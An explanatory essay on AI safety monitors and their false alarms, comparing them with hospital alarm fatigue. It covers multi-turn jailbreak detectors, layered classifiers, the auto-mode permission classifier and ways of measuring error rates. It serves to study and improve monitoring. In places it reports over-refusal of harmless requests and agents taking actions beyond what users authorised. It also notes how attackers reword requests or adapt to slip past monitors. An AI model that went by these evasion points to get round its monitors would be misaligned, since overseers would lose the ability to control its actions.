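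Schirmer and colleagues compared E-valuator with a single calibrated threshold on their mathematics problems and two sets of harmful content. The threshold caught more of the harmful single replies, while E-valuator caught more of the harmful multi-turn conversations. On mathematics, the high-probability versions of the two methods caught similar shares of wrong answers. The version of E-valuator with the 1/α limit went over its 5% and 10% budgets on one model's answers, which can happen when the ratio is only an estimate.

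The single threshold also raised its alerts earlier, about halfway through the wrong mathematics solutions. This comparison is a little unfair to E-valuator because the average delay covers only the failures each method caught. A method that catches an extra, difficult case near the end looks slower than one that misses it.

The two studies differ on whether accumulation is worthwhile, possibly because their scores differed in quality. Sadhuka's scores were weak, with an area under the ROC curve between 0.59 and 0.70, so a single step provided little information and adding up steps helped. Schirmer's mathematics grader was a newer model built for the task, and one low score from it may have been enough. A company with a strong classifier should probably start with the single threshold, which is simpler and doesn't need a separate estimate for every turn.

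The quality of the scores limited the results more than the choice of test did. With Llama Guard's scores on multi-turn conversations, no method reached 80% sensitivity, even when many false alarms were allowed.

### Guarantees against misses

A company can calibrate for misses instead. Schirmer and colleagues apply the same two procedures to harmful examples, choosing the strictest threshold that keeps the miss rate within its limit. This doesn't limit the false alarm rate, which was high in their mathematics tests when the limit on misses was low. The sample-size condition then applies to harmful conversations, which are much harder to collect. A company needs at least 59 of them to be 95% confident of missing no more than 5%.

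This guarantee is also more fragile, because people who want harmful answers have a reason to change their behaviour to avoid the monitor, while harmless users have no reason to try to set it off. Later harmful conversations may therefore not resemble the ones in the calibration set.

*Learn then Bet* (2026) builds the error budget into the monitor's training, so that the monitor learns a score suited to the limit it must meet. The method has proven bounds on both false alarms and misses. It also uses the same examples for training and calibration, which could help when labelled conversations are scarce.

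### Classifiers that read the whole conversation

Sequential tests combine scores after a classifier has produced them. A classifier can also take the whole conversation as input and detect how turns relate, for example that a user has returned to a request the model refused earlier.

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that works in two stages. The first stage summarises each message separately. The second compares the summaries and can look back at particular words in any message. This takes much less computation than processing the whole text at once, where the computation grows with the square of the text's length. The researchers trained the detector on about 99,000 conversations, half of them harmless, including some they designed to resemble harmful ones. They tested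 it on another 14,038.

| Detector | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage classifier | 92.1% | 2.8% | 3.3 |
| Same message summaries, averaged | 75.6% | 4.6% | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four messages | 36.2% | 3.4% | 1.5 |

The second row is the most informative comparison because its detector has the same first stage but averages the summaries, and so ignores the order of messages. Comparing messages both raised sensitivity and reduced false alarms, which moving a threshold can't do. The last row's low score suggests that much of the evidence lies more than four messages back, though that row also used a different model with no special training for this task.

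The classifier's precision was 96% on this test set, where about 42% of conversations were harmful, but it would be only about 3% if one in 1,000 were harmful. The 2.8% false alarm rate also assumes a single verdict on each conversation. If a company ran the classifier after every message, false alarms would accumulate again, and the company would need to recalibrate the classifier on each conversation's highest score. The classifier reads at most the last 24 messages, so in a 100-turn conversation it would see only the last 12 turns.

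*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct test against turn-by-turn monitoring. Its system needs no training. It extracts 15 kinds of fact from the conversation, such as whether the user has stated a harmful aim and whether the reply gives substantive help, and applies ten fixed rules to them. Four rules apply within a single turn and six link neighbouring turns. Every rule requires some substantive help from the model, so a user's suspicious request can't raise an alert by itself. Each alert lists the rule and the turns that triggered it, so a reviewer wouldn't have to search the conversation for them.

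The researchers compared it with four guard models, classifiers that screen messages for harm. The guard models judged each turn separately, and a single flagged turn counted as an alert for the whole conversation. The table shows the guard model with the highest sensitivity on each test set.

| Test set | Guard model: sensitivity | Guard model: false alarms | SpecGuard: sensitivity | SpecGuard: false alarms |
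|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 62.7% | 3.0% | 98.4% | 2.8% |
| SafeDialBench, English | 48.8% | 0.9% | 96.9% | 10.7% |
| SafeMTData | 58.3% | 6.5% | 90.7% | 3.6% |

SpecGuard caught far more harm than the guard models, but it didn't consistently raise fewer false alarms. The conversations averaged fewer than five turns, so the guard models had little opportunity to accumulate errors. They also ran with their standard settings and would have caught more harm with lower thresholds.

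Li and colleagues measured the value of linking turns by switching off the six rules that do so. With those rules on, SpecGuard caught 381 more harmful conversations across the three test sets and raised only 20 more false alarms. But the four single-turn rules alone caught more than any guard model, so most of SpecGuard's advantage must come from something other than the linking rules, perhaps from the extracted facts, some of which summarise earlier turns.

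SpecGuard's false alarms also accumulate. It applies its rules at every turn, and once a rule matches, the alert stands for the rest of the conversation. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 10.7% over five turns would become about 90% over 100 turns, and the guard model's 0.9% would become about 17%. Clustering would make both figures lower, but a detector that takes earlier turns into account still isn't necessarily safe for long conversations.

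In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) train a monitor to judge, before the model sends each reply, whether that reply would complete what the user needs to cause harm. A student who asks innocent questions about a sensitive subject should then get answers as long as the answers don't add up to something dangerous. The researchers trained the monitor on harmful conversations paired with similar harmless ones, and they report low over-refusal and much better detection than existing monitors.

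### Unrepresentative data and weak scores

All the calibration methods assume that the calibration set resembles live traffic. When it doesn't, the guarantee can fail. In one of Gao's tests on AI agents, thresholds meant to give at most 10% false alarms gave 18.7% to 20.0%.

Even when the overall false alarm rate is right, one group may have a much higher rate. At a 5% budget, one of Gao's monitors wrongly flagged 2.7% of harmless cases, but both of its false alarms came from the same group of tasks, where the rate was 14.3%. Two false alarms are too few to prove much. Still, a company that wants a false alarm rate below 5% for toxicologists has to calibrate the monitor on toxicologists' conversations, including at least 59 harmless ones.

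No calibration method can make up for a score that contains too little information. Another of Gao's monitors had an area under the ROC curve of 0.92 for single attempts at a task. But when each case covered up to ten attempts and Gao allowed false alarms on only 5% of harmless cases, the monitor caught none of the 38 harmful cases.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found the same problem when using sequential detectors to notice a decline in a model's reasoning. With a 5% false alarm budget, the best detector in one study caught 6.7% of the changes, hardly more than chance. In another study, on long dialogues, detectors caught at most 11% within 33 turns. Many of the dialogues meant to serve as the normal baseline were getting worse from the first turn, so for one of the scores most detectors had no threshold that met the budget. A safety monitor could have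 the same problem if harmless conversations tend to score higher as they get longer.

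## Delays, second checks and milder responses

A company can reduce the harm from false alarms even if its monitor's scores are only moderately accurate. It can wait to see whether a high score lasts, check the case again, or choose a response that does little damage if the alert is wrong. Hospitals have been trying all three approaches for longer than AI companies have.

### Waiting to see if it lasts

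*Signal processing, human factors, and modelling to support bedside care* (Görges, 2011) describes an observer who spent 200 hours in the rooms of intensive-care patients on ventilators and logged 1,214 alarms. Staff acted on 280 of them. For the other 934, nobody qualified came, or someone was there but did nothing about the alarm. The median alarm lasted 17 seconds.

Görges calculated that requiring a problem to last 14 seconds before the alarm sounded would have prevented 51% of the 934 alarms. Requiring 19 seconds would have prevented 67%. He also suggested silencing alarms automatically while staff washed or turned a patient or cleared the airway, which had set off 152 of the 934. Combining this with the 19-second delay would have left 274 alarms, only about 33 fewer than the delay alone, presumably because most of those 152 alarms were short.

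A delay also holds back useful alarms. About 548 alarms in total lasted less than 15 seconds, and the 14-second delay would have removed about 479 of the 934. By subtraction, perhaps 40 to 70 of the 280 alarms that staff acted on were that short. Some probably ended quickly because a nurse was already there and fixed the problem, in which case waiting would have lost a few seconds.

Pierson (2009), in *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU*, thought such a delay might be safe if the alarm still sounded at once when the heart or breathing stopped. *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors* describes a "Smart Alarm Delay" on some monitors, which depends on how far and for how long a reading is over the limit. A conversation monitor could similarly raise an alert at once for an extreme score and wait for more evidence when the score is borderline.

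Averaging readings over time also removes brief alarms. Devices that measure blood oxygen usually display an average over several seconds. According to *A Conversion Formula for Comparing Pulse Oximeter Desaturation Rates*, 3-second averaging counts about six times as many severe drops as 16-second averaging, so the longer average hides about five in six of them. This is a benefit only if such brief drops are harmless.

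A delay and a wider limit together can remove nearly all alarms of one kind. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates that lowering the limit for a slow heartbeat from 40 to 35 beats a minute would remove 8% of those alarms, a 10-second delay would remove 55%, and the two changes together would remove 97%. The researchers call these figures hypothetical maximums and say it is debatable whether the changes would be safe. A similar study of oxygen alarms, *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit*, did not assess how many real emergencies the new settings would miss or detect late.

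The simplest delay is to wait for two flagged turns in a row. Suppose a monitor with a d′ of 3 wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns, independently. Over 100 turns, acting on the first flag would interrupt 63% of harmless conversations, while waiting for two in a row would interrupt about 1%. The company could get the same interruption rate by acting on single flags with a higher threshold. The table compares how often the two methods catch harm, counting only flags on the harmful turns.

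| Length of the harm | Higher threshold | Two flags in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 turn | 24% | 0% |
| 2 turns | 42% | 56% |
| 3 turns | 55% | 70% |

Waiting for a second flag is the better method for harm that continues, but it is useless against a single dangerous answer, so it would suit a monitor for delusional spirals much better than one for weapons. It also works only if the second flag is based on new evidence. If the monitor rereads the first flagged message on the next turn, it may flag the same words again, which would delay the false alarm by one turn without preventing it.

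### Smoothing scores within a reply

Some monitors score every token while the model is still writing, so a long reply gives them thousands of chances to make an error. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with this in a probe that reads the model's activations. In training, they averaged the probe's scores over 16 neighbouring tokens so that one stray high score could not cause a whole reply to be flagged. In use, the probe keeps a running average of its scores that gives recent tokens the most weight.

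If the errors on 16 tokens were independent, averaging would cut their random variation to a quarter. Neighbouring tokens have a lot in common, so the real reduction is smaller. Averaging still seems to make the score better and not just stricter, because it let fewer attacks through when Cunningham and colleagues held the refusal rate on ordinary conversations constant.

Averaging lets a little extra harmful text out before the average rises. A few tokens will rarely matter, but a hundred might. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug, found while testing an earlier system, that let users receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. The bug made one tester's attack look at first like a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly every forbidden question.

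### A cheap check and a stronger one

Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers on examples that an AI model wrote from a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version, limited to chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate on 5,000 sampled conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 additional refusals.

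For the next system, Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier that used about a third as much computation in front of a stronger one. The first classifier read all traffic and escalated about 10% of it to the second. Because the first classifier could only escalate, a false alarm at this stage used some extra computation but blocked no answers, so its threshold could be low. Together, the two classifiers used 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43%, of the computation the stronger one would have needed to read all traffic.

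In the final version, an activation probe replaces the first classifier. It takes almost no extra compute and escalates about 5.5% of traffic. The system bases its decision on a weighted average of the scores from both stages. In a month of real traffic starting in December 2025, it flagged 0.05% of queries, or about one in 110 of those the probe had escalated. At that rate, flags would interrupt 4.9% of 100-query conversations if they were independent, though some of the flags may have been correct.

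Cunningham and colleagues contrast the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which looks like an almost eightfold improvement. But the older figure is an increase in refusals on a sample of conversations, while the newer one is a share of queries, and the two systems also covered different kinds of weapon. Their own comparison of four designs is fairer:

| Design | Production traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
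|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reading both sides | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 0.050% | 3.5 |

By this measure, refusals fell by about a third from the first design to the last. The biggest drop came from using one classifier to check the user's message and the reply together. Adding a second stage hardly changed the refusal rate, but it made a good detector practical to run.

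The lower refusal rate does not seem to have led to more harm. Testers found one high-risk weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the first design. At the first design's rate, they would have found about four in 198,000 attempts, so some of the difference could be luck.

### When two checks make the same mistakes

If two checks each wrongly flag 1% of harmless messages and their errors are independent, they will both flag the same harmless message only 0.01% of the time. If the second check instead repeats 30% of the first one's mistakes, the rate is 0.3%, which is 30 times as high. Two classifiers trained on the same examples may well share mistakes, such as flagging a toxicologist's harmless questions.

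When an alert needs both checks, shared errors leave more false alarms than independent errors would, but they also cause fewer misses. If each check catches 90% of harmful messages, the system catches 81% when their errors are independent and 90% when both checks miss exactly the same messages.

A second check therefore removes more false alarms if it uses different evidence. If a loose electrode makes a heart monitor report that a patient's heart has stopped, a normal pulse in the blood pressure reading would expose the mistake. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine*, a review of 69 publications, found strong evidence that software can help, but most of the work was on technically false alarms. The reviewers want more work on alarms that are correct but need no action. A second check helps less with those because it may only confirm that the alarm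 was accurate.

Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence that combining different types of check helps. Their probe agreed less with a text classifier than two text classifiers agreed with each other, and pairing the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than pairing the two classifiers. They measured this on attempted attacks, so it is better evidence about misses than about false alarms. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did, so scientists depend most on the second stage to clear their requests.

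### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so high approval rates alone are weak evidence of careless review. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than permission prompts.

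In auto mode, a classifier takes over most of these decisions. Some low-risk actions, such as reading files, skip it. For the rest, the first stage gives a quick yes or no, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it says to block, the same model looks at the same text again and reasons before it decides. Anthropic reported these error rates:

| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real dangerous actions | Misses on 1,000 artificial data thefts |
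|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look cleared about 95% of the false alarms, though one might expect a model to repeat its own mistakes. Separation on the real actions, measured by d′, improved from about 2.9 to 3.6. If Anthropic had instead raised the first stage's threshold until its false alarm rate fell to 0.4%, that stage alone would have caught about 59% of the dangerous actions, compared with 83% for the two stages. These figures are rough because the 17% that the two stages missed represents only about nine actions, so the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

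The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's actions, but not Claude's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that Claude can't use them to influence the classifier's decision. This makes the check more independent than self-assessment, but it also removes some context that could show an action is harmless.

#### People as the second check

Anthropic also compared auto mode with people. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode stopped 937 (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real developer, so they may have been less careful than usual.

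A person might add little as a second check, because testers and the classifier often missed the same commands. Testers stopped six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They would have stopped about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. The commands that the classifier missed may have been the ones that looked least dangerous to anyone.

Results on harder cases are much worse. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test on deliberately ambiguous tasks in which auto mode wrongly blocked 22 of 111 harmless actions and missed 115 of 142 that went beyond what the user had authorised. Some of the missed actions never reached the classifier. Ordinary work contains far fewer ambiguous tasks, but the test suggests that the 0.4% and 17% figures are unreliable for vague instructions.

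#### What follows a denial

When auto mode blocks an action, Claude gets the reason and usually looks for a safer way to finish the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is there, the process ends. Anthropic points out that a 0.4% false alarm rate would be a serious problem if every false alarm ended the session, but normally Claude only has to retry once.

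At that rate, independent false alarms would take about 5,000 checked actions to reach the limit of 20. A session that reaches either limit therefore probably involves a task the classifier keeps blocking, such as a security engineer's work, so it makes sense to ask a person about it. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto saw at least one block in about 10% of its sessions. Some of those blocks were surely correct.

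The classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. The response is milder when a separate probe flags a web page as possibly containing instructions meant to hijack the agent. The probe adds a warning and lets the agent keep reading, so a false alarm only makes the agent read an unnecessary warning.

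### Asking before refusing

A chatbot can also respond mildly, for example by asking what the user is trying to do. Suppose a service has 1,000 false alarms. If it blocked the user each time, and each user had to spend 45 minutes rebuilding, users would lose 750 hours in total. If it instead asked a question that took half a minute to answer, they would lose about 8 hours. Even if it then blocked a tenth of them after hearing their answers, the total would be about 83 hours.

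*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) introduces TrajSafe, a monitor that can respond to each turn in several ways. It can let the message pass, add a small caution, have the chatbot ask about the user's purpose, limit the detail of the answer, steer towards a safer goal or tell the chatbot to refuse. In training, TrajSafe lost reward for any intervention in a harmless conversation. In a harmful one, it got full credit for one or two interventions and less credit for three or more.

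The researchers tested it on 132 harmful and 146 harmless conversations with simulated users. They chose harmless requests that look risky. The comparison monitors were standard safety classifiers, and when one of them flagged something, the chatbot received a warning in its instructions. These are the results with the chatbot Llama-3.1-8B:

| Monitor | Harmful conversations that succeeded | Harmless turns with an intervention | Harmless conversations refused |
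|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | – | 13 of 146 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 61% | 7.3% | 32 of 146 |
| GPT-oss-safeguard | 30% | 23.2% | 81 of 146 |
| TrajSafe | 10% | 5.4% | 17 of 146 |

Llama Guard 3 and TrajSafe (second and last rows) intervened on similar shares of harmless turns, but Llama Guard's warnings led to 19 extra refusals, while TrajSafe's interventions led to four. The user evidently still got some kind of answer after most of TrajSafe's false alarms.

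A test on exam questions gives the same impression. TrajSafe intervened on about 13% of questions from a general-knowledge benchmark. Nearly all of these interventions must have been false alarms, yet the chatbot's accuracy fell only from 68.7% to 68.3%. The losses were mostly in law and medicine. In some cases the chatbot treated an exam question about a patient as a real consultation and recommended a specialist.

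TrajSafe had an advantage in the test because its training included harmless requests from the same benchmark family. The simulated users are a bigger limitation, because real users may resent being asked about their motives and real attackers can lie. In one example, a simulated parent wanted to hide spyware on a teenager's phone. TrajSafe intervened on the two requests that made the secrecy explicit and allowed three that presented the same kind of monitoring as ordinary parental control. Guo and colleagues regard this as a success, but it also shows what an attacker might gain by rewording a request.

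### Exemptions, appeals and repeat alerts

Another mild response is to fall back to a weaker model, which does little harm to the user when that model can answer correctly, as with many of the science questions that Claude Fable 5 declined. It is better still to avoid the false alarm, which a company can do by verifying who the user is. In the earlier example where 5% of users have all the false alarms, verifying half of those users and relaxing the monitor for them would halve the total while exempting only 2.5% of all users. Someone could steal or misuse a verified account, so a toxicologist's exemption should probably cover only toxicology.

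Appeals happen only after a false alarm has done its damage, but they reduce the time spent on review. If only a tenth of wrongly flagged users appeal, the 833 hours of review in the earlier example fall to 83. However, the people who appeal don't necessarily have the strongest cases, because a harmless user may give up while a determined attacker has good reason to appeal.

Repeat alerts should be the easiest to remove. The system can group all the alerts that one message keeps setting off and show the reviewer a single one. Once the reviewer clears that message, the system can score the conversation again without it and raise a new alert only if the rest still exceeds the threshold. Muting the whole conversation instead would be dangerous, since the user might say something new and worse.

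### Fewer alarms and healthier patients

Hospitals can give alarms different levels to match the danger. Fidler, Pelter and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units*, suggest one beep when the heart rate falls below 50, two below 43 and continuous beeping below 35. Nurses can also change the limits for each patient, but Fidler and colleagues found that this achieved little in practice.

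They analysed 23,624 heart rate alarms from the San Francisco units that Drew and colleagues had studied. Staff changed the limits for 51% of the patients who had such alarms, typically after about 18 hours. The median change was five beats a minute for the upper limit and one for the lower, and alarms did not become less frequent. For one patient, staff lowered the limit from 50 to 48, and 41 more alarms followed in under three hours because the heart rate stayed just below 48. Similarly, raising a safety monitor's threshold slightly would do little to reduce false alarms for a crime writer whose ordinary messages all score well above it.

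Programmes that combine several changes do better. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* (Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues, 2021) describes a programme that trained nurses in an Iranian intensive care unit to prepare patients' skin for electrodes, replace the electrodes daily and adjust alarm limits and delays. False alarms fell from 552 in 100 hours of observation before the training to 255 in 100 hours after it, and the share of alarms that got an effective response rose from 38.9% to 46.9%.

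The second result is less impressive than it sounds, because the number of effective responses fell from 270 to 245. Their share rose only because there were fewer alarms in total. True alarms rose from 141 to 262, which training alone doesn't easily explain. The patients may have been sicker in the second period, and the study had no comparison unit that could rule this out.

There is better evidence that adding a reminder to another programme, the CEASE bundle, speeds up responses. *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* reports that nurses given both responded about 15% to 23% faster than before, while those given only the bundle did not improve. It cites an earlier study by Lewis and Oster in which alarms fell by 31% after a hospital introduced the bundle.

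None of these results shows that patients were better off. Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026) conclude in their review, *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, that combined programmes are associated with fewer nonactionable alarms and safer monitoring, but safer monitoring does not necessarily mean fewer deaths or injuries. *Evidence-based practices for prevention and management of medical device alarm fatigue* reports fewer "adverse outcomes" among surgical patients after a change in practice, but the baseline group had only 30 cases. Many of these outcomes also seem to be staff errors rather than injuries, because the categories include threshold settings and technical operation.

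Few trials of new alarm systems have shown a benefit to patients, partly because serious harm from a missed alarm is rare. If such harm happened to one patient in 1,000, a trial would need about 47,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new system had halved the rate. That is too many for a single intensive care unit, but a chatbot company could run a trial of this size because it has that many users in an afternoon.

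## Measuring false alarms in real use

Before running a trial like that, a company has to know its monitor's false alarm rate, which depends on what the company counts. Suppose 1,000 harmless users of a coding agent each have ten 20-turn conversations in a month. Each turn takes five requests to the model and produces 500 tokens. The monitor raises 100 false alarms, each on a different turn, across 50 conversations from ten users.

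| Unit | Total | With a false alarm | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 100 million | 100 | 0.0001% |
| Request | 1 million | 100 | 0.01% |
| Turn | 200,000 | 100 | 0.05% |
| Conversation | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |
| User | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |

All five rates describe the same month, and the last is 10,000 times the first. Published figures also vary with the unit, as OpenAI's estimates of distress per user and per message do. Users will probably care most about the rate per conversation or per month, while a company planning its review team needs the number of alerts per day.

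### Flag rates

Companies often publish a flag rate, the share of all traffic that raises an alert. This includes correct alerts. The 0.05% of queries that Cunningham and colleagues report is a flag rate, for example. Anyone who also knows the precision can convert it:

false alarm rate = flag rate × (1 − precision) / (1 − base rate).

When harm is rare, dividing by (1 − base rate) barely changes the result. If 20% of those flags were correct, the false alarm rate would be about 0.04%, and if 80% were correct, it would be 0.01%. The flag rate is therefore a rough ceiling on the false alarm rate, so a low flag rate still means that harmless users are rarely flagged.

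Changes in a flag rate are harder to interpret. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) point out in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that if a social network takes down more hate speech than last year, people may have posted more of it, the platform may have looked harder for it, or the platform's rules may have changed.

### Thresholds on new traffic

Even an accurate false alarm rate applies only to the kind of traffic it was measured on. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, but 26% of those from the graduate-level GPQA, though both sets are harmless. A company could honestly publish either number, but a research chemist who relied on the 1.5% figure would expect far too few false alarms.

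Ordinary chat traffic varies less, but still enough to change how many alerts reviewers get. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 opening prompts from WildChat. The same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large public collection. A company that had hired reviewers for 10,000 false alerts a day might get 20,000 to 36,000. When the thresholds were instead set to flag 1% of the LMSYS prompts, they flagged 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat prompts, so on WildChat they would miss harm that the company had enough reviewers to catch.

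Karne filtered both collections the same way and removed conversations already marked as toxic. But 46% of the WildChat prompts were in English, compared with 79% of the LMSYS prompts, and 28% of the LMSYS prompts contained markers in place of personal information. The comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the extra flags, some of which may have been correct.

Systems can also refuse a smaller share of live traffic than of the data used to set their thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds for three of their systems using a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat (in one system, only for the second stage). On Anthropic's traffic, all three refused less than 0.1%, and two refused less than 0.05%.

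#### A threshold that detected length

The worst failure of this kind appears in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026). The paper studies "conversational risk accumulation", in which a conversation gradually becomes dangerous although no single turn looks bad. Its risk score combines three signals: how far the conversation has moved from its starting topic, how much sensitive information has come out, and whether the model has begun to refuse less. At a threshold that caught 90% of the gradual attacks in CoSafe, a set of 1,800 test conversations, the score also flagged all 120 harmless conversations in a sample from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared.

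The cause was a length confound. Every gradual attack in CoSafe has three user turns, and every conversation in the comparison group has one, so a program that only counted turns would separate the groups perfectly. A conversation with one turn can't drift from its topic, so the comparison group scored almost exactly zero. The threshold was 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ShareGPT conversations had 2 to 16 user turns, and apparently any normal change of subject was enough to exceed it.

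Many conversations in the comparison group were direct attacks in a single message, so the monitor's perfect record on that group didn't measure its false alarm rate. When Mishra and colleagues compared three-turn attacks with harmless three-turn chats, the area under the ROC curve was 0.083, far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The harmless chats usually scored higher than the attacks because the monitor gave higher scores to conversations that stayed on one subject.

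To remove the confound, the researchers wrote a new test set in which every conversation has eight user turns, and trained a detector on it. That did not solve the problem of new traffic. On about 1,000 ShareGPT conversations, the learned detector flagged 11.6% with a threshold from the first version of the test set and 20.0% with one from a reworded version. (The 20.0% appears consistently in the paper, but one of its tables gives zero instead of 11.6%.)

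Mishra and colleagues now recommend setting the threshold on harmless chats from outside the test set, which is sensible and similar to conformal calibration. For one version of the detector, raising the threshold from 0.476 to 0.492 reduced the share of ShareGPT conversations flagged from 100% to zero. The scores are bunched so tightly that a small change in traffic could easily push them back over the threshold. The researchers also measured the zero on the same conversations they had used to choose the threshold. They report that sensitivity rose from 90% to 100% after this change, but raising the threshold can't increase sensitivity on the same scores, so at least one of those figures must be wrong or come from a different run.

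Their definition of harmless also matters, because they removed ShareGPT conversations that contained keywords associated with unsafe content. This probably removed some real attacks, but also conversations from the toxicologists and crime writers who set off most monitors.

### Finding the misses

Reviewers who read only alerts can measure a monitor's precision but not its sensitivity, because they never see the unsafe content it missed. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the two can differ. Bluesky is a social network that publishes its moderation decisions. The researchers judged 1,000 posts that its default service had labelled as harmful and agreed that 83.7% were unsafe. They then judged 1,000 random posts and found 27 unsafe ones, of which the service had labelled six. That is a sensitivity of 22%, though with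 so few cases the true figure could be from about 9% to 42%.

Weighting each kind of label by how often the service used it in 2025 gives a precision of about 95% for the service as a whole. The sample's 83.7% is lower because the researchers sampled nine kinds of label about equally. They agreed with every pornography label they sampled, and pornography made up most of the labels the service applied. They agreed with about half of the "rude" labels, which were much rarer.

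None of the 973 safe posts in the random sample had a label, so the false alarm rate is probably below 0.3%. The formula for flag rates gives a more precise estimate of about 0.03%, based on 0.6% of posts being flagged and 95% precision.

Random sampling takes much more work when harm is rarer. In the earlier example with suicidal users, the monitor leaves 98,866 users without an alert, and 15 of them show signs of suicidal planning. To find 30 such misses, reviewers would have to check about 198,000 users. At five minutes each, that would take about 2,060 eight-hour shifts.

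Wei and colleagues show in simulations that stratified sampling takes much less reviewing. Reviewers read more of the cases that a classifier scores highly, where misses are more likely, and then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose they check the 1,000 highest-scoring users without an alert and find 12 of the 15 misses. They also check 1,000 of the other 97,866 users and find none. There could still be about 290 misses among those 97,866, and the monitor's sensitivity could be anywhere from 31% to 92%. Stratified sampling saves the most work when the classifier that chooses the cases is good at spotting what the monitor misses, so it should preferably be a different classifier from the monitor's.

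Sampling also reduces users' privacy, because strangers read conversations that nothing had flagged. A company could ask for volunteers, although people who volunteer may have less to hide. It could also have an AI model read the sample first, but the model may miss the same things as the monitor.

#### When reviewers disagree

Reviewers don't always agree on what counts as harmful. Singh and colleagues' two main reviewers agreed on 91% of posts. In OpenAI's tests, clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations agreed 71% to 77% of the time. They were judging the replies, but judging whether a user is in danger is hardly easier.

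When a harm is rare, labelling errors can outnumber real cases even if reviewers seldom make them. If reviewers wrongly label 1% of harmless cases as harmful, a random sample of 10,000 users without an alert will contain about 100 false misses and one or two real ones. Reviewers therefore need to read every apparent miss a second time.

Some cases will remain borderline, so the company can publish precision as a range. If two reviewers agree that 250 of 1,000 alerts are correct and 600 are false, but disagree about the other 150, precision is between 25% and 40%.

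Missing context causes some of the disagreement. Singh and colleagues agreed with 91% of Bluesky's labels on posts that started a thread but only 72% of those on replies, which they had to judge without seeing the rest of the thread. Reviewers of chatbot conversations have the same difficulty when they see only the flagged message.

#### What appeals can prove

Appeals already provide some labels. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) treat successful appeals as a minimum count of errors. If a platform removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal, at least 4.7% of its removals were wrong by its own standard. If it had promised an error rate of at most 3%, it missed that target unless more than 36% of the reversals were themselves mistakes.

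The count of false alarms found through appeals is a minimum, however few people appeal, because the missing appeals could only raise it. A low count therefore doesn't show that false alarms are rare. The method also can't count false alarms in reviews that users never learn about.

### Silent trials

A company can test a new monitor in a silent trial, or shadow deployment. The monitor scores live conversations and logs its alerts but does not act on them, so users get the same replies as before. Cunningham and colleagues' 0.05% figure comes from such a trial.

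If the old monitor runs on the same traffic as the new one, the company can find out which raises more false alarms by labeling only the conversations on which they disagree, because the rest add equally to both counts. For example, if the new monitor flags 300 conversations that the old one clears, and the old one flags 500 that the new one clears, reviewers need to label only those 800, even if the trial covered millions. This comparison doesn't measure how much harm both monitors miss.

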